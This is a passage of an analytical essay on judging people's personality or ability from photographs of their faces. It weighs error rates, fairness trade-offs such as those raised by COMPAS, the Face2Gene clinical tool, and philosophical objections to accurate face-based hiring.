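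Results also vary around the average from one workplace to another. In 80 per cent of settings, the correlation for structured interviews lies between 0.18 and 0.66, partly because some employers design them more carefully than others. Even 0.18 is more than twice the correlation for the face score.

These estimates are in dispute. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading because it corrects some methods for range restriction and not others, and because it compares traits, such as cognitive ability, with techniques, such as interviews, that can measure many traits. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections are unrelated to their principle of making no correction without a sound basis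 for estimating its size. The outcome could change how the ordinary methods rank, but a face score would still be a weak predictor. Even if the old figure of 0.51 for ability tests were right, a face score that correlates with IQ at 0.15 would correlate with performance at only 0.08.

*Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) defends weak predictors more generally. Supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of performance, depend heavily on who does the rating, and only 20 to 30 per cent of their variance reflects the person rated. A test with a correlation of 0.20 explains 4 per cent of the variance in ratings, but 13 to 20 per cent of the part that any test could predict. This is a good reason not to dismiss a correlation of 0.20. For a face score with a correlation of 0.07, the same reasoning raises the share explained from 0.5 per cent to about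 2 per cent.

The strongest case for face scores is at a company with far more applicants than it can interview. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* says that structured interviews are hard to use for screening on that scale, but it lists ability, personality and integrity tests as measures that employers can buy ready-made and use quickly. If the company kept only the top 1% of applicants, selecting them by face score would raise average performance by about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with about 0.56 for a conscientiousness questionnaire. The questionnaire takes each applicant a few minutes and costs the company little more than the photograph does. Applicants can slant their answers, but they can also choose, light and edit their photographs.

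## How much error is acceptable when people are classified?

Even the best hiring methods misjudge many applicants, and medical tests and courts also make mistakes. Banning every classification that is sometimes wrong would rule out almost all of them. It can even make sense to act on a prediction that is probably wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because an unnecessary refusal annoys the customer but a fraud can cost the bank the whole amount.

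### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a person has a probability p of belonging to a category. Anyone who puts the person in it risks a false positive, with probability 1 − p. Anyone who leaves the person out risks a false negative, or miss, with probability p. If correct decisions cost nothing, classifying is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive is less than p × the cost of a miss. Rearranged, the rule is to classify when

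p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the classification is right. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applies the rule in reverse to a man considering a biopsy for prostate cancer. If he would have the biopsy at a risk of 20 per cent but not at a lower one, the odds are 20 to 80, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

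At the face network's average correlation of 0.24, about 19 per cent of the people it places in the top tenth for a trait belong there. The odds are 19 to 81, or 0.23, so the network is worth using only if a false positive is less than about a quarter as harmful as a miss. Vickers and colleagues measure the result as a net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives multiplied by the harm of a false positive relative to a miss. Suppose the network picks 100 people out of 1,000, 19 of them correctly. If a false positive is a fifth as harmful as a miss, the net benefit is 19 − 81 × 0.2, or about 3, which is as good as finding three of the right people with no false positives. If it is a third as harmful, the net benefit is −8, which is worse than not using the photographs.

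The 19 per cent is an average over everyone the network picks. Someone whose face score barely reaches the top tenth has about a 16 per cent probability of being in the top tenth on the trait itself, and someone whose face score is three standard deviations above average has only a 28 per cent probability. If wrongly picking someone is as bad as wrongly passing someone over, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent to justify picking them. Under the bivariate normal model, about one person in 20 million has a face score that high.

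### Who pays for the mistakes?

The man considering a biopsy faces both risks himself, so he can set the cost ratio. In lending and hiring, one party usually sets it, and many of the mistakes harm the other. Elkan discusses a table researchers have used for a set of German loan applications, with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid. He points out that the table is inconsistent, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

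That correction is right for the bank's accounts, but those accounts leave out the applicant's losses. For someone who would have repaid, a refusal may mean not buying a house. A face score that passes the test on the bank's costs alone could therefore fail it once applicants' losses are included.

Courts have the same problem in a more serious form. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a defendant who will reoffend is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as labelling a defendant who will not reoffend as high-risk. By the rule above, a court that accepted the lower figure would treat defendants as high-risk when their chance of reoffending exceeded 28 per cent. With a ratio of 15, the threshold would be 6 per cent. One kind of mistake harms defendants and the other harms future victims, and no formula can determine how much of one harm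 is worth how much of the other. One reasonable test is whether people would accept the ratio if they did not know whether they would be a defendant or a victim.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of face scores can reply that people judge faces anyway, and judge them badly. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas almost always did as well or better. Robyn Dawes later showed that even crude formulas that give every piece of information equal weight often beat experts.

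The formulas in this research used relevant information, such as school grades or past behaviour. They did well because they combined it consistently, which does not help much when the information is poor. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS had access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant, but a formula with only two was nearly as accurate, and so were people with little or no experience of criminal justice.

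A face score is probably more accurate than one stranger's glance at a photograph, since single raters in Kleisner and colleagues' study could tell almost nothing about IQ. But structured interviews and questionnaires predict job performance far better than face scores do, and employers can use those instead. If the concern is recruiters' prejudice about looks, an employer can remove the photographs from applications, which costs less than buying software to score them.

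### When the errors fall on one group

A program can have an acceptable error rate overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure whether a program treats groups equally, and two papers prove that the most natural ones conflict.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a program that gives each person in two groups a probability of belonging to a category. They set out three fairness conditions. The probabilities should be calibrated, so that 30 per cent of the people in each group who are given a 30 per cent probability do belong. The average probability given to people who belong should be the same in both groups, as should the average given to people who do not belong. All three conditions can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the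 category is equally common in both groups.

When the share of people who belong to a category differs between two groups, a calibrated score can have the same average among members in both groups, and the same average among non-members, only if it predicts perfectly. Suppose a share b of a group belongs to the category, and members score P on average and non-members N. The group's average score is then b × P + (1 − b) × N. Calibration makes this average equal to b, so N + b × (P − N) = b. If P and N are the same in both groups but b differs, this equation must hold for two values of b, which is possible only if N is 0 and P is 1.

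Chouldechova proves a similar result for programs that sort people into two classes. She links the false positive rate (the share of people outside the category whom the program puts in it) to three other quantities:

false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

Here v is the share of positive classifications that are right, and m is the share of people in the category whom the program misses. If v and m are the same for two groups but b is not, the false positive rates must differ. In her data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If, in both groups, 60 per cent of the people a program called high-risk reoffended and the program missed 40 per cent of those who reoffended, it would wrongly call 42 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend high-risk, compared with 26 per cent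 of the white ones.

This explains how both sides in the dispute over COMPAS could be right. The newsroom ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The program's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both races.

Weak predictors make the conflict worse. Suppose 15 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another belong to a category, and a calibrated face score correlates with the trait at 0.24 within each group. The score stays close to each group's average because it contains so little information about individuals. People who do belong to the category would receive an average probability of about 17 per cent in the first group and 6 per cent in the second. A photograph usually also shows a person's apparent group, so a network can learn this difference without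 being designed to.

The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues holds for any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so it is no reason to prefer human judges. The proof does mean that a company cannot call its product fair without saying which measure of fairness it is using. In hiring, the measure that matters most to applicants is the share of suitable people in each group whom the employer turns away.

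### Being refused by everyone

The cost-ratio rule deals with one decision at a time, but people apply for many jobs and loans. Suppose someone applies to 20 employers, each of which interviews a fifth of its applicants. If the employers choose independently, a typical applicant has about a 1 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of 20) of being refused by all of them. If all 20 use the same face score on the same photograph, and their applicants are much alike, the same fifth of applicants gets every interview and 80 per cent get none. Each employer still makes as many mistakes as before, and the fairness measures are unchanged.

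This could easily happen. By 2021, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies were using screening software from one company, HireVue. Rival products can also make the same mistakes if their developers train them on the same data, and hardly anyone has a large collection of faces paired with test scores.

An employer who hires by a silly rule, such as neat handwriting, mostly harms the business, and it is hard to see why a rejected applicant would have a right to a better rule. The moral complaint becomes serious when the same rule shuts a person out of most jobs in a field. Using a face-scoring program this way would need a strong justification even if the program were accurate, and there is almost none if its predictions are weak. If half of all applicants would do a job well, and face scores correlate with performance at 0.07, then about 49 per cent of the people refused everywhere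 would have done the job well.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, in which the organisation sets a minimum standard and draws at random among those who meet it. In this example, using a lottery instead of picking the top fifth by face score would lower the success rate only from 54 to 50 per cent, and would select a different set of people each time.

### Finding out and objecting

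A person can correct a mistake only if they know about it. Wang and colleagues think that anyone subject to such a decision should be able to see the data about them, understand the reasons and ask for a review. They found that none of the eight systems they examined closely provided this satisfactorily. Defendants, for example, could not challenge the information that COMPAS held about them, although errors in criminal records had led to wrong scores. Wang and colleagues also cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which an automated system led to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents and eventually to the government's resignation.

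Face scores are especially hard to contest. If a bank rejects someone over a bankruptcy that never happened, they can show that the record is wrong. A job applicant with a low face score for conscientiousness has no false record to correct, because the photograph really is theirs. Their best evidence against the score would be a personality test or a record of past work, and an employer willing to consider those could have used them instead of the photograph.

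The employer is unlikely to notice the mistake either, since a rejected applicant goes to work elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that HireVue trains its models on people its clients have already hired, so the data include no direct evidence about applicants the clients rejected.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues combine several of these complaints into a general argument against predictive optimisation, their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, HireVue and a tool for predicting child maltreatment. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections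 and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases.

Besides unequal errors and the difficulty of contesting decisions, they object that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave school because the family is moving, so extra tutoring would be pointless. Developers also predict what they can measure, such as an arrest or a sales figure, instead of what they care about. Accuracy falls when a system is used in a new setting. The medical software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but a later study found 0.63. Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. People also change their behaviour to suit the system, and those who know how it works benefit most.

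Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws come from the way developers build such systems, so technical fixes cannot remove them. They conclude that predictive optimisation is illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify each system before anyone uses it.

A personality score from a photograph estimates a present trait, so it does not quite fit the definition until an employer uses it to predict how someone will work. Most of the objections then apply more strongly than they do to COMPAS, which at least uses a defendant's record.

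The main reply is that several of the objections apply to any way of making decisions. Interviewers also rely on poor substitutes for what they want to know, and candidates rehearse for interviews. Johnson and Zhang, two defenders of prediction whom Wang and colleagues discuss, point out that hand-written rules tend to be crude, that interest groups can influence them, and that officials rarely test whether they work. A system with all seven flaws could still be better than what it replaces. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if no better alternative exists.

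The objection about predictions and decisions is also weaker in hiring than in schools. A school needs to know which students its help would benefit, which is a different question from who is likely to leave. An employer mainly needs to know how well each applicant would do the job, so a good prediction would provide most of what it needs. The authors also picked their eight cases for their serious consequences, so those cases are little guide to minor uses. They find one such use, a travel agency predicting who will want a holiday, much less objectionable.

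These replies weaken the claim that the whole category is suspect, but they don't remove the need for justification. The developer has the data and knows the error rates, while the people it classifies usually have neither. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a less sweeping approach. It proposes that before building a system, organisations discuss whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. A face score for hiring would be hard to justify on either ground.

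### A face classifier that doctors accept

Clinical geneticists already use software that classifies people by their faces, and it is often wrong. Many rare genetic syndromes alter the face, so doctors have long used facial features as clues. For *DeepGestalt*, Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018) retrained a face-recognition network to do the same, using 26,190 images of patients with 216 syndromes. The network compares a new photograph with each syndrome and lists the most similar ones. Doctors use it through an application called Face2Gene.

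On 502 real cases, the network put the right syndrome first 60 per cent of the time and in its top ten 91 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses at random, the figures were 3 and 18 per cent. Several of the researchers worked for FDNA, the company that makes the software, but an outside test gave fairly similar results. *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools* (Reiter, Pantel and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on 4,796 images, the software put the right syndrome first 56 per cent of the time and in its top ten 79 per cent of the time.

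If a ten-name list includes the right syndrome 79 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of the listed names are right, less than half the personality network's 19 per cent. The program also lists syndromes for people who have none. When Reiter and colleagues gave it photographs of 323 unaffected people, its 30 suggestions included Angelman syndrome, a rare condition that impairs development, for 83 per cent of them.

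Doctors tolerate these errors because a laboratory can usually check the suggested diagnosis. In *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 German geneticists, and 12 reported good experiences with Face2Gene. Nine used it before molecular genetic testing, to get a first idea of the diagnosis. One geneticist said, "We would never make a diagnosis based on this alone". After a wrong suggestion, patients may lose some time and perhaps worry. A missed diagnosis can do far more harm, since patients with rare genetic disorders wait four to five years for a diagnosis on average, and an early one can lead to screening for heart defects and other problems.

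The patient bears the risk of a mistake but also benefits from a correct answer. The clinics described in the interviews ask for separate consent before they upload a photograph. A low score does no harm by itself, because the doctor can still order the test. The link between the face and the trait is also better understood, because a genetic change affects both the patient's health and facial development. Doctors therefore have reason to expect the tool to work in another hospital, although they still need to test it there.

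The same software would be dangerous in other settings. According to Healthcare IT News' *Study*, the developers warned that insurers and employers could analyse facial images to discriminate against people with existing conditions. Even with the same error rate, an insurer's use of the program could only harm the person photographed.

### Conditions for tolerable error

The comparison suggests that a high error rate is tolerable under the following conditions, which should be stricter the more a mistake can hurt:

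- The score leads to better decisions than the best practical alternative, after counting the costs to the people it misjudges.
- A better test follows before anything serious happens, and people with unfavourable scores can have it too.
- Those who risk being misjudged stand to benefit, or have freely agreed to take part.
- They know about the score and can get someone to reconsider it.
- The mistakes do not keep falling on the same people or the same group.

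#### Group-level research

A researcher who uses face scores to compare groups makes no decision about any individual, so most of the conditions are easy to meet if the participants have agreed and nobody publishes individual scores. Wang and colleagues note that social scientists often use rough substitutes for what they want to measure, and that this matters less for aggregates than for individuals.

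Research that compares groups using personality scores predicted from faces is hard to defend. Suppose salespeople score 0.2 standard deviations higher than accountants on an extraversion questionnaire. If face scores correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.24, the difference in face scores would be only about 0.05 standard deviations. A researcher would need about 6,800 people in each occupation for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with about 390 using the questionnaire. A large photo collection can include that many people, but a difference that small could also arise because salespeople smile more in photographs, and a larger sample would not remove that bias. A wrong conclusion about a whole occupation or ethnic group can hurt people who never took part.

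#### Advertising

If a shop uses face scores to decide who sees an advertisement for hiking boots, a false positive briefly shows someone an irrelevant advertisement and costs the shop a fraction of a cent. A campaign that is wrong about 81 per cent of the people it targets may still cover its costs, and the people it misses lose almost nothing.

Misclassification matters more when an advertisement offers something important. Kleinberg and colleagues mention the concern that women might see advertisements for lower-paid jobs than men do. People who never see a job advertisement don't know that they missed it, so they cannot complain. Correct classifications can also do harm. A casino that looks for impulsive people harms them more when it identifies them correctly. The cost-ratio rule doesn't work in such cases because it assumes that a correct classification is better for everyone than a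 mistake.

#### Dating

A dating service might use face scores to suggest partners with compatible personalities. If a suggestion is wrong, the two people can find out by talking, which is a far better test than the photograph. The users are also the people who would benefit from a good match.

If the service hides people with low scores, the same users will be hidden from nearly everyone and will never learn why. The service should therefore use the scores only to change the order of suggestions, tell users that it does so and let them switch it off. Showing the scores to other users would be worse, since strangers may well believe a label such as "neurotic" on someone's profile. Even with these safeguards, the scores add little, because users can fill in a personality questionnaire and judge each other's photographs for themselves.

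#### Hiring

Hiring meets almost none of these conditions. Employers have better methods. Applicants suffer most of the harm from a wrongful rejection and get nothing in return for the risk. Few could decline the test without giving up their chance at the job. Rejection usually ends the process, so the applicants who most need a better test don't get one. If many employers buy the same product, the same applicants will be rejected each time.

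An employer could avoid some of these problems by using the score only to add people to the interview list. A false positive would then take up an hour of an interviewer's time, and the interviewer would correct the mistake. But at a correlation of 0.07 with performance, the extra candidates would be hardly better than ones chosen at random, and random selection needs no photographs or software.

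## Would it be wrong to judge people by their faces if the predictions were accurate?

Some objections to face scores would no longer apply if the scores became accurate. Andrews and colleagues, for instance, blame the harm on bad science, because a policy based on a false theory of people will end up hurting them. Anyone who would still object to an accurate program needs a different argument.

A hypothetical case can test the possible reasons why this would be wrong. An insurance company is hiring claims handlers. It rejects Ana because a program predicts from her photograph that she would do the job badly, and it rejects Ben because he scored low on an IQ test. In this example, both methods correlate with later job performance at 0.9, more than twice the figure for the structured interview, the best real method. Each ranks two applicants correctly about 86 per cent of the time, and neither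 makes more mistakes about one sex or ethnic group than another. Ana did not choose her face any more than Ben chose his reasoning ability. If the company treats Ana worse than Ben, neither the error rate nor the lack of choice can be the reason.

### Judging people by what is typical of others

Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to what is typical of people who share some feature with them. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on computer profiling, describes a well-qualified and ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. If an employer rejects her because other young women leave to raise children, she can reply, "Don't judge me by my group!" Ana can make a similar objection, because the program marked her down for looking like people who did badly. Guenzel and colleagues call reading personality from faces statistical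 discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because it relies on features that people can hardly alter.

The complaint depends on the idea that it is wrong to judge anyone by what is typical of others. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer rejects this idea in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), where he calls generalisations "an unavoidable feature of our decision-making existence". Nobody can study every person in depth before every decision. He defends generalisations about traits that are more common in a group than among people at large, such as the claim that teenagers are relatively bad drivers.

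Testing individuals also relies on generalisation. A dog shelter that tests a pit bull with a child-sized doll assumes that dogs that attack dolls are more likely to attack children. The company predicts Ben's work from how people with similar IQ scores have done. If generalising were wrong in itself, the company would have wronged Ben too, and any interviewer would wrong the people they interview.

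Schauer shows that generalising is not always wrong, but he does not show that every accurate generalisation is acceptable. An employer who refuses to hire young women because they leave more often may be right about the average, and most people would still condemn the policy. A rejected young woman's own complaint is that she is an exception. That complaint helps Ana less, because an accurate program misjudges fewer people, and Ben could make it too whenever the test misjudged him.

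### Treating people as individuals

The company may have failed to treat Ana as an individual. According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher who does not regard statistical discrimination as wrong in itself, you treat someone as an individual when you use all the relevant information reasonably available to you, including statistics. Munch and Knudsen discuss this definition in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. If the company refused Ana without reading her application, it failed to treat her as an individual, but it also failed to treat Ben as one if it looked only at his test. An accurate face score is relevant information too, so by this definition a company that had the score and ignored it would not be treating Ana as an individual.

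The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson objects that this definition turns a complaint about how we relate to a person into "a much more general requirement of epistemic conscientiousness". That duty to be careful with evidence applies equally to someone identifying mushrooms. He developed his alternative in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) and in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), where he argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone's personhood.

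Eidelson restates the argument in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020). People are individuals in the morally important sense because they can shape their own lives. Respecting them as individuals therefore means giving reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of the choices by which they have done so. We need not ignore other facts, because we can recognise that people run their own lives and still make careful predictions about them. Judging someone without regard to their choices is like judging a work of art without regard to everything the artist did to the materials. An employer makes this mistake by rejecting someone for an old conviction despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

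By this standard, the company wrongs Ana if it uses the photograph instead of the evidence of her choices, such as ten years of evening classes, but not if it weighs the photograph along with that evidence. The same is true of Ben and his test.

If we gave people's choices proper weight, a face score would also add little. If a record of past work correlated with conscientiousness at 0.9 and a face score at 0.7, with unrelated errors, the record alone would leave 19 per cent of the variance unexplained. Adding the face score would reduce this only to 16 per cent.

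A program that responds to Ana's smile, clothes and choice of picture uses evidence of her decisions, while one that responds only to her bone structure does not. On Eidelson's account, the second program may therefore be less respectful, even though scientists would find it more convincing because it measures the face itself.

Munch and Knudsen doubt that respect for individuality and respect for autonomy are the same. Someone who wrongly locks you up violates your autonomy, but does not obviously disregard your individuality. They also point out that treating a person as an inanimate object ignores their autonomy without treating them as a member of a group, so equating the two does not explain why group membership features so often in complaints about not being treated as an individual. They propose instead that we treat people as agents and base our judgements on evidence of their beliefs,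 desires and intentions.

Eidelson can answer the prison example because he thinks autonomy requires us both to leave people's choices alone and to take those choices into account when we judge them. A jailer violates the first requirement, and a stereotyping employer violates the second. Munch and Knudsen's point about groups is harder to answer, but it concerns what the wrong should be called. Their own proposal gives much the same result for Ana, since a jawline is poor evidence of what anyone intends.

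Eidelson's account does separate personality from intelligence in another condition, which requires anyone who predicts a person's choices to leave room for that person to choose differently. Predicting that Ana will be careless means predicting her choices, whereas predicting that Ben will be slow to solve a problem is mostly about what he can do. A company that treats a low conscientiousness score as settling how Ana will behave therefore fails to allow for her choosing differently, and it does not wrong Ben in this way when it predicts his ability.

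### Demeaning treatment

Deborah Hellman, another philosopher of law, starts from the premise that all people have equal moral worth. In a 2008 book she argued that sorting people is wrong when it demeans some of them, meaning that it treats them as lesser. Whether it does depends on the social meaning of the act and the power of the person doing it. If a school principal seats pupils on the left or right of the hall by surname, nobody has much to complain about. Seating Black pupils on the left and white pupils on the right demeans the Black pupils because of what segregation has meant, however good their seats. This would be true whatever the principal intended, and even if the seating were based on an accurate prediction about the pupils.

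Ana has a stronger complaint than Ben if face-reading carries a meaning that testing does not. It probably does in societies where experts once used faces and skulls to justify slavery. But people with low face scores are not a recognised group with a history of mistreatment. Ana's complaint would be much stronger if the program gave lower scores for features associated with a despised group, even if the scores were accurate.

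Social meanings also change, and people disagree about them. Eidelson distinguishes acts that are disrespectful by nature from those that are disrespectful only by convention, such as raising a middle finger. He accepts that breaking a convention can be a real insult, but argues that some conventions are regrettable because they make valuable practices insulting. Hellman's supporters can reply that an employer cannot escape a convention by meaning well. That is right, but it implies that face-scoring might demean people in Germany today without demeaning anyone in a society that had never heard of physiognomy.

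Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that wrongful discrimination is wrong mainly because of its harmful effects. Ana and Ben have each lost the same job, so on his view any moral difference between their cases must come from wider consequences. For example, if many employers used the same program, people with low face scores might become a recognised and stigmatised group.

Sophia Moreau argues that we can wrong people by failing to treat them as equals in several distinct ways, including unfairly subordinating them, leaving them without a basic good and infringing their right to "deliberative freedom". This is roughly the freedom to make decisions about one's life without constantly having to consider how others regard some trait. If any employer, landlord or date could score Ana's face, she would have to consider it whenever she posted a picture or applied for anything, whereas Ben has to think about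 his IQ only when someone tests him. It is hard to say which of these freedoms people have a right to, since everyone has to consider some of their traits when choosing a career. A right not to have strangers constantly assess one's mind seems a reasonable candidate.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Ana may also object to what the company believes about her, regardless of how it acts. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that beliefs themselves can wrong people. In a standard example from this debate, a white woman at a Washington club in 1995 ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner there, to fetch her coat. If most of the Black men at the club were staff, she had some statistical grounds for assuming that he was too. On Basu's view, she could still have wronged him by believing it. We care how other people think of us, and can reasonably want them to relate to us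 as people instead of predicting us as they would predict the weather.

Moral encroachment is the view that a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake morally. If nine out of ten boxes contain uniforms, it is reasonable to believe the next one does. If nine out of ten Black men at a club work there, defenders of moral encroachment say it is not yet reasonable to believe this man does, because a mistake would insult him and repeat an old wrong.

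The philosopher Georgi Gardiner and other critics reply that only evidence can justify a belief. They argue that moral stakes affect how carefully we should check and what we should do, but cannot make a well-supported belief unreasonable. Gardiner also argues that racist beliefs usually fail by ordinary standards of evidence. The coat incident fits her argument, because Franklin pointed out that all the attendants wore uniforms, which the woman had overlooked.

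The company might also say that it has no firm belief about Ana, only an estimate that she would probably do badly. Sarah Moss defends moral encroachment and extends it to beliefs about probability. She argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics.

Moral encroachment does little to explain why refusing Ana would be worse than refusing Ben. The stakes are the same for both, and a sufficiently accurate program provides the extra evidence required. Basu's broader objection to treating people as things to predict applies however accurate the program is, but it also applies to Ben's employer. Ana's case still differs from Ben's, because he at least got to answer questions and nobody asked her any.

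### Reading what people have not disclosed

Most objections to face scores weaken as the scores become more accurate, but the privacy objection gets stronger because the scores reveal more. An accurate program could show an employer how anxious, clever or agreeable a job applicant is, although she has told nobody and may not want the employer to know. People have a strong interest in deciding who learns such things about them, and an inference can undermine that interest if a stranger learns as much from it as from being told.

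Ana still has privacy to lose even though she shows her face to everyone. Nobody needs permission to notice that a colleague looks tired, because anyone who looks can see it, but the program would extract something that people cannot see. In the same way, a passer-by may look at a house, but someone who uses a heat camera to find out which room the family sleeps in has learned something that the walls concealed. Ana cannot avoid showing her face in public, and she uploaded her picture to let people recognise her, not to let them measure her mind.

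Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019. It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, if they are also hard to verify and used in important decisions. An organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person the inference is about could challenge it afterwards.

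A more accurate program would help Ana's employer meet only the accuracy requirement. The company would still have to show that a face is an acceptable basis for judging a claims handler. The proposal does not establish what makes a basis acceptable, so a separate moral argument is needed. Its practical strength is that the company has to make that argument.

Ana has a clear privacy complaint that Ben lacks. Ben knew that he was taking a test, what it was for and roughly what it would reveal. His consent was imperfect, since refusing would have ended his chance at the job, but he could have refused. Anyone who finds Ana's picture can score it without her knowledge, for any purpose, even years later.

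### When a changed character does not show

Guenzel and colleagues raise moral objections to using their own method in hiring. They say discrimination by race or sex may not be the most pressing problem, because programmers can adjust a screening algorithm to give equal outcomes across groups. They find it harder to decide whether an employer may choose by face within a group, for example by screening out white men whose faces predict less desirable personalities. They argue that this violates autonomy and respect for individuality, and weakens people's incentive to change.

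They do not develop the claim about autonomy, but Eidelson's account offers one way to do so. People partly shape their own characters, and an employer who infers character from a fixed feature ignores their part in shaping it. As in Ana's case, this is a stronger objection to using the face instead of evidence about what someone has done than to using the face at all.

The argument about incentives is more original. Employers who reward conscientiousness give disorganised people a reason to become more organised. If employers reward a conscientious-looking face instead, someone may become more organised and gain nothing, because the change does not show. Marius Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton that meaningful personal growth could go unnoticed, which would give people less reason to attempt it.

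A perfectly accurate program would detect the change, so this objection would not apply to it. But a program can be very accurate overall and still fail in this way. If one person in twenty becomes much more conscientious and their faces stay the same, a program that classifies everyone else correctly is 95 per cent accurate and wrong about every person who changed. The consistency that Guenzel and colleagues found between older and newer photographs of the same person could hide real changes in character.

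If face-scoring became widespread, incentives would shift towards appearance. Guenzel and colleagues expect that people might then edit their pictures or even have cosmetic surgery. Ben is in a better position because, although adults' IQs are fairly stable and effort may not help him much, a new test could show any improvement in his reasoning.

How much this matters depends on how widely employers use face scores. If only one company does, Ana has good reason to become more organised, because her colleagues, friends and other employers will notice. If nearly every employer screens by face before looking at anything else, she may never get the chance to show them that she has changed.

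### Is physiognomic AI wrong in itself?

Stark and Hutson (2022) take the strongest position in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank things like a person's character, capabilities and future prospects from physical or behavioural characteristics. They call it "unjust in principle and in practice" and want lawmakers to abolish it.

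Some critics reject safeguards such as consent, transparency and human review because these shift the question from whether to use face-reading to how to use it. They ask readers to imagine phrenologists measuring skulls throughout public life while a supervisor checks their work. They argue that neither the supervisor nor measuring everyone equally would make the practice acceptable.

Stark and Hutson argue that better data will not fix the problem, because reliable judgements of character from external features are both unjust and "epistemologically impossible". If such judgements are impossible, no program can make them accurately and the moral question never arises. The correlations between photographs and test scores are weak, but they are enough to show that the claim of impossibility is too strong. The claim of injustice therefore needs an argument that does not depend on impossibility.

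Stark and Hutson ask whether we want to live in a society where physiognomic AI routinely informs decisions about people's lives, and say that we must undoubtedly answer no. The support for that answer is weaker than their confident wording suggests. Many people would agree with it, but perhaps because they expect the predictions to be inaccurate. People have repeatedly used face-reading to rank races and classes, which is a strong reason for caution with any new version but does not show that every possible use is unjust.

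The definition is also very broad. Answers to an IQ test are behavioural characteristics, and a computer that scores them infers capabilities, so Ben's test may count as physiognomic AI. Software that helps geneticists recognise rare syndromes may count too, because it uses the shape of a face to infer a condition that is often a disability. Stark and Hutson could narrow their target to systems that rank people's worth or prospects by their bodies. This would exclude the geneticists and still cover Ana's employer. But the wrong would then depend on the ranking and its consequences, so safeguards might matter after all.

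### What makes Ana's case worse?

Besides privacy, the two cases differ mainly in the reasons the company can give. It can tell Ben that claims handlers have to work through complicated problems, and that he found similar problems hard. He may resent this, but the reason concerns something the job requires and something he did. The company can tell Ana only that people who look like her tend to do badly, which doesn't explain what she lacks or how she might make up for it.

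Someone who cares only about results will see no difference here, since the company's customers get equally good service either way. But an employer also has obligations to the people it turns away, and one of them is arguably to judge applicants on grounds connected with the work. That obligation would rule out some uses of tests and allow some uses of the face. If a courier firm used an IQ test only because the scores happened to predict punctuality, Ben's complaint would be much like Ana's. A director who casts an actor for his face, however, is judging him on something the part requires.

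If the company told Ana in advance, asked for her agreement, read her application and gave the face score only the weight it deserved, most of her complaints would weaken. Two modest objections would remain. She would still have a weaker reason for her rejection than Ben has, and the practice might still demean people because of its history. The case against an accurate program is therefore strongest when companies use it in the cheapest and most tempting ways, such as scoring people secretly and rejecting them on the score alone.

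### Does intelligence raise a special worry?

Intelligence tests like Ben's also have a bad history, since American officials used them to choose people for sterilisation. If the social meaning of face-reading can make it wrong, the social meaning of IQ tests can count against them too, especially where people use the scores to argue that some groups are inferior.

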